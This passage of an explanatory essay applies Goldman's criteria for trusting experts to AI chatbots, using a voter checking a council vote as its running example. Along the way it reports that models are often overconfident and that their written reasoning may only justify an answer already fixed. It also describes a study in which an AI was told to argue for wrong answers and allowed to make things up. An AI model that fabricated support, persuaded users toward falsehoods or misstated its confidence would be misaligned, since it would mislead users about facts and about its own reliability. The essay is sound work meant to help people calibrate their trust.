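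The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a novice can still have reasons for thinking that the expert has good reasons. A patient who can't read a scan may know that the radiologist has read thousands, and that surgeons act on her reports. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a novice choose between two experts who disagree:

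1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including credentials such as degrees;
4. the experts' interests and biases; and
5. their track records.

A user whose two chatbots give different answers is in this position, and a user with one chatbot can ask the same questions about that chatbot.

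The list matters less for some claims than for others. Goldman calls a statement esoteric for a novice who can't tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric for one who can. "The flood wall would have held" is esoteric for almost everyone. A statement about how the candidate voted is esoteric only until the voter finds the minutes, which anyone can read. The voter is like a juror who has heard two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. The voter can similarly ask whether the AI's source was in a position to know about the vote.

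### Arguments

An expert's argument can justify a novice's belief directly or indirectly. It does so directly when the novice sees that the premises are true and support the conclusion, which seldom happens when only experts can assess the premises. It does so indirectly when the novice judges how well the expert performs in the debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't assess the answers. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may also be a sign of mastery, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give such replies without mastering the subject.

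That warning applies much more strongly to AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

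The AI's advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. Speed and fluency are therefore almost useless as signs that an AI knows the subject. If it could make an equally convincing case for either answer, a convincing case has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence that the answer is right.

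An AI's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues note that the step-by-step reasoning current models write out can be a plausible justification for an answer already fixed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "Epistemia" for what happens when users accept fluent, plausible text instead of evaluating it, and feel that they know something without having done any work to judge it. They argue that a search engine returned several documents for the reader to judge, whereas a chatbot merges them into one confident text. This contrast is too sharp for chatbots that cite their sources, but it holds for users who never open the links.

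Users can still learn something from an AI's argument by picking out the parts they can check. For example, a voter can look up the claim that "the minutes of the March meeting record four votes to three", but a paragraph on a candidate's long-standing scepticism about public borrowing gives them nothing specific to look up, however well it reads.

### Agreement between models

A novice can easily ask a second chatbot, and agreement between two experts is often good evidence, but it is weaker evidence when they share influences. Goldman points out that people who work in the same field commonly do, even if neither has influenced the other. A novice therefore can't settle a dispute by counting the experts on each side. If creationists came to outnumber evolutionary biologists, Goldman would not consider that a reason for novices to believe them.

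AI models have more in common with each other than most human experts do. Marchal and colleagues worry that models trained on overlapping data and for similar objectives will come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same ways. Suppose two AIs each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If the second AI repeats four-fifths of the first one's mistakes, an answer they agree on is right only 83% of the time, barely better than the 80% for one AI alone.

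For the county vote, it matters where each AI looked. Two chatbots that both found the Courier's article still have only one source between them. If the second chatbot found the minutes, the voter should rely on the minutes.

Disagreement is more useful, because at least one of the answers must be wrong, which gives the voter a reason to look further. If two similar models had agreed, the voter might have seen no reason to check.

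### Appraisals and interests

Degrees and professional licences are appraisals by people who already know the field. The nearest equivalents for an AI are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and audits like those by NewsGuard and public broadcasters. An appraisal helps a novice only if the test resembles the novice's question. Marchal and colleagues complain that most tests of factual accuracy are narrow sets of questions drawn from fixed collections of text, while the systems people use must handle changing information. A high score in medicine or law is weak evidence that an AI will be right about votes in a small county.

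A user who knows only an AI's average score also can't tell how consistent it is. Suppose two models score 95% on a test that asks each question once. One always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, while the other has a 5% chance of failing on any question each time someone asks it. If the testers asked every question five times, the first model would be right all five times on 95% of the questions, and the second on only 77%. Repeating a question can expose the second model's mistakes, but the first model will give the same wrong answer every time.

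Goldman gives the common-sense advice that if only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other. An AI's developer usually has no stake in a county bond, but it does have a stake in the AI seeming reliable, because people pay for an AI they trust. This gives the developer a stronger motive to make the AI accurate where customers notice mistakes than where they don't.

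Training can also give an AI something like an interest. Marchal and colleagues argue that current models pursue accuracy mainly as a means to an end, such as earning a reward in training. A model might check that a citation exists because its training rewarded real citations. If graders preferred answers that sounded complete, the same process would teach it to produce those. Users can't look up what a model's training rewarded the way they might look up who pays an expert witness.

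Goldman thinks novices have more trouble detecting a bias shared by a whole field than one expert's financial interest, because the other experts they would consult have the same bias. The same problem arises if several developers train their models in similar ways, because comparing their chatbots won't reveal a fault that all of them have.

### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Novices can count how often an expert was right, even if they couldn't judge the answers when they were given, because some statements that only experts can assess at one time can be checked by anyone later. In 2000, an ordinary person couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will know. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, novices can conclude,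 without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer has some special way of knowing.

Repairs work the same way. A car owner who couldn't have named the fault can see that the car now starts. These successes are impressive partly because a lucky guess is unlikely. A doctor who picks an effective medicine has chosen it from thousands, whereas someone guessing how a politician voted will be right about half the time.

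A user can build a track record for an AI by asking it questions whose answers are already in a reliable document or will become clear later. The voter might ask it about ten past council votes and check its answers against the minutes. An AI that is right 75% of the time would get all ten right only about 6% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence that the AI is more accurate than that. A perfect score is much weaker evidence that the AI is right 99% of the time rather than 90%, because the more accurate AI would get all ten right in about 90% of such tests and the less accurate one would still do so in about 35%.

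The record also has to come from similar questions. The voter could mark the AI's answers on the ten test votes only because all ten have minutes, and the AI probably found those minutes too. Its success therefore shows that it can read minutes, but doesn't show how it responds when it can find only a fake newspaper.

Track records also go out of date. Goldman allows novices to extend trust from proven experts to the people they train. For the same reason, a developer's next model deserves some of the trust the last one earned, but a company can change the model behind a familiar name without its users noticing. One group of psychologists measuring trust in AI had to change models partway through their experiments because OpenAI had withdrawn the first one.

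### Whether people's trust follows accuracy

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four psychology experiments on whether people learn how reliable an AI is. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI, and could change their answers. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The researchers had told the AI which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up.

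The third experiment was the hardest test for the AI. In the fifth conversation, it had to talk participants out of a correct answer that they were, on average, 95% confident in. The researchers randomly chose which participants would see the right answer after each conversation. The table gives the share who switched to the AI's wrong answer.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
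|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Participants who saw the right answers learned to discount the bad adviser. Those who didn't see them followed the bad adviser 48% of the time and the good one 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment, participants answered questions they were unsure about and got no feedback. They followed the AI 90% of the time after it had given four right answers and 89% of the time after it had given four wrong ones. They rated the consistently wrong AI as making mistakes somewhat more often, but followed it anyway.

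Trust seems to start high and fall when people see mistakes. In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers without telling participants which kind they had, although 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly afterwards. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and with the human's 65%.

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people, because developers don't normally tell a chatbot to defend a wrong answer. Four conversations are also a short record, and participants weren't allowed to look anything up. The finding about feedback is still worrying for the county voter, since someone who never sees the minutes gets no feedback either.

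More encouragingly, people who know something about a subject can get some help from hearing an argument. The third experiment's first four conversations also covered questions participants felt confident about. In those conversations, even without feedback, the AI won over 81% of those who disagreed with it when it defended the truth and 48% when it defended a falsehood. When it gave only a one-line hint, truth made no such difference. In the first two experiments, where participants were least sure of their answers, the researchers found no advantage for true claims in the final conversation.

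An AI's wording also affects how much people trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read an AI model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimate the chance that each was right. People who read the models' normal explanations would have rated a right answer above a wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities the models computed internally would have done so 75% to 78% of the time. The models' explanations therefore left out information about their reliability that was present in those probabilities.

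Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. "I am sure" raised their confidence and "I am not sure" lowered it, whatever the model's internal probability was. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched that probability, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, perhaps because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. These are old models, and newer ones may express doubt better. But readers who respond to length and tone can still be misled by any model whose longer or more confident answers aren't more likely to be right.

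In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its first answer was right and worse when it was wrong, so urging people to trust less would make them miss some correct answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested displays that show a chatbot's confidence, on questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. After participants learned which answers were correct, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points where the display had shown high confidence and 0.41 where it had shown low confidence. The difference is small, but it suggests that companies that overstate a chatbot's confidence lose more trust when users find out the truth.

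### Whether the AI's word replaces the user's own reasons

Philosophers disagree about what users should do with their own opinions once they have good evidence that an AI is an authority on a subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word replaces the hearer's other reasons on the question. Jennifer Lackey thinks the hearer should treat it as a very strong reason and add it to the others. Bell notes that the same choice arises with AI systems that act like experts.

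The argument for novices replacing their own judgment with the AI's is that they make good advice worse by mixing in their own guesses. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, the user is right about 60%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree 42% of the time, and the AI will be right in 86% of those disagreements. A user who always follows the AI will be right 90% of the time, while one who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements will be right only 75% of the time.

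People seem to make this mistake. When participants in the exam-question experiments overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. The gap is modest because they tended to overrule the AI on questions where it was often wrong.

Lackey objects that replacement leaves people defenceless when an authority says something terrible. If a normally reliable pastor tells a member of his church that women are inherently inferior to men, replacement seems to justify believing him. A defender could say that the pastor is no authority on that subject. But the churchgoer needs their own reasons to recognise the limits of his authority, and replacement requires setting those reasons aside.

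Adding reasons also works better in the numerical example, if the user does it properly. The AI's answer has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the user's hunch has one of 1.5, so the user should still side with the AI whenever they disagree. The advantage is that the user knows how confident to be, which is 93% when they agree and 86% when they don't. If the user was at the meeting and is 99% reliable about what happened there, then by the same calculation they should keep their own view with about 92% confidence, whereas under replacement they would abandon it.

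Adding the AI's answer to one's own reasons is therefore the better rule, as long as users are honest about how weak most of those reasons are and don't count the same evidence twice. A voter who had already read the Courier's article, for example, would count it twice by treating the AI's repetition of it as new evidence. Someone with only a vague impression of the candidate will do nearly as well by replacing it with the AI's answer, provided that the AI has earned that much authority on county votes.

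### Deferring to an AI that nobody can see into

An AI is opaque when people can't follow how it reaches its answers. Bell reads Amber Ross's work on appropriate deference to opaque AI systems (2024) as an example of treating an AI like a human testifier. That approach naturally starts with human experts, whose reasoning is usually opaque to laypeople too. A patient doesn't refuse a diagnosis just because the radiologist can't explain it in terms the patient would understand. Rejecting an AI with an equally good record only because its workings are hidden would be a double standard.

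The comparison is imperfect because other radiologists can follow the first one's reasoning and correct it, which protects the patient even if the patient understands none of it. If nobody understands how an AI works, its users lack that protection and have to rely more on its track record. People also have a fair idea of how human experts fail. They can safely assume that a surgeon who can repair a heart valve knows which side of the body the heart is on. Jones and colleagues describe AI performance as often inconsistent and unpredictable, so an AI's success on hard questions is a less reliable guide to its success on easy ones.

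*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) applies eleven criteria for credible expertise and finds that a language model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that none of the main theories of testimony justifies trusting one automatically. DuVall also considers Goldman's definition of an expert outdated for language models. That definition requires a large stock of true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions, and it is disputed whether a model has beliefs at all. A novice can still use Goldman's five kinds of evidence without settling that dispute, because they can count a model's correct answers whether or not it has beliefs.

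It is most reasonable to defer to an AI when it has a record on the same kind of question, under similar circumstances, and when somebody would notice if it began to fail. A weather forecast meets these conditions, since everyone finds out the next day whether it rained. An AI's opinion on whether the bond's flood wall would have held meets hardly any of them, because without the wall nobody can check. A voter who cares about that question would do better to rely on independent engineers' reports, and to use the AI to find and explain them.

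### Asking the AI about itself

Some users will ask the AI whether it is reliable. The AI would then be vouching for itself, which is the circularity that Elizabeth Fricker wanted hearers to avoid. If a reliable AI and an unreliable one would both answer "yes, but please check important facts", the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

An AI's admission of doubt deserves more weight than its statement of confidence. Marchal and colleagues report that models often misjudge the limits of their own knowledge and tend to be overconfident. If an AI says it couldn't confirm the vote, the voter has a reason to look elsewhere and loses little by doing so.

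The user can escape the circle by asking questions whose answers can be checked without trusting the AI. "Which document records the vote, and where can I find it?" is a better question than "Are you sure?" because the voter can open the document. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to be able to state what would make a conclusion no longer hold, and users can ask for this too. A useful reply would be "I would be wrong if the March minutes record a vote in favour."

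Users can also test whether the AI is just agreeing with them. The voter can ask in one new conversation why the candidate voted against the bond, and in another why the candidate voted for it. If the AI accepts both assumptions, the voter knows to ignore its answer on this question. If it corrects one of them, it has passed only a weak test, since it could be repeating the Courier both times.

It takes some expertise to know which benchmark matters or which past questions are similar enough, so a sceptic could call the whole approach indirectly circular. This is a serious difficulty for esoteric questions, and a novice who can't overcome it should be less confident in the AI's answer. It is a much smaller problem for the county vote, because reading minutes takes no expertise.

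### A procedure for the voter

A voter asks an AI whether a candidate voted against a flood bond, and it answers "Yes." The voter should first consider whether the answer could change their vote. If they will support the candidate either way, they don't need to check it. Otherwise, they should start with quick checks that could settle the matter.

1. **Find out what the answer rests on.** If the AI cites the minutes, open them and make sure that they record this candidate's vote on this bond. If they do, stop. If the AI gives no source, ask for one, and ignore how long or confident the answer is.
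2. **Look for the official record.** If the AI cited only the Courier, ask it where the county publishes its minutes, then go there. If the minutes record the vote, believe them over the AI and stop.
3. **Look at the source's other articles.** This takes a couple of minutes. If nearly everything the Courier prints attacks this candidate or promotes a rival, treat its article as no evidence and go back to the credence held before reading it.
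4. **Look for someone else who was there.** An established newspaper that sent a reporter would count, but another site with the same text wouldn't. A second chatbot is worth asking only if it finds a source the first one missed.
5. **Ask the county clerk.** A phone call takes longer than the other checks, but it is likely to settle the question.

The voter should stop checking when another check would take more time than it is worth. Suppose, as before, that the voter started with a credence of 0.2 and that 30% of sites like the Courier are planted. The Courier's article raises the credence to 0.39, so a voter who acted as if the candidate had supported the bond would have a 39% chance of being mistaken. If avoiding that mistake is worth an hour of the voter's time, the expected loss is about 23 minutes, so a ten-minute call to the clerk is worthwhile.

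If step 4 turns up an established paper's report of a vote against the bond, with a likelihood ratio of 9, the credence rises to 0.85. The remaining risk is equivalent to about nine minutes, so the voter can reasonably skip the call. If the paper instead reports a vote in favour, the credence falls to 0.07 and the call is even less worthwhile.

A campaign volunteer about to print the claim on 5,000 leaflets should call the clerk in either case, because a 15% chance of misleading thousands of voters is much worse than losing ten minutes. If the clerk doesn't answer and there are no meeting minutes or other witnesses, the volunteer should leave the claim off the leaflet, and the voter should choose between the candidates on other grounds.
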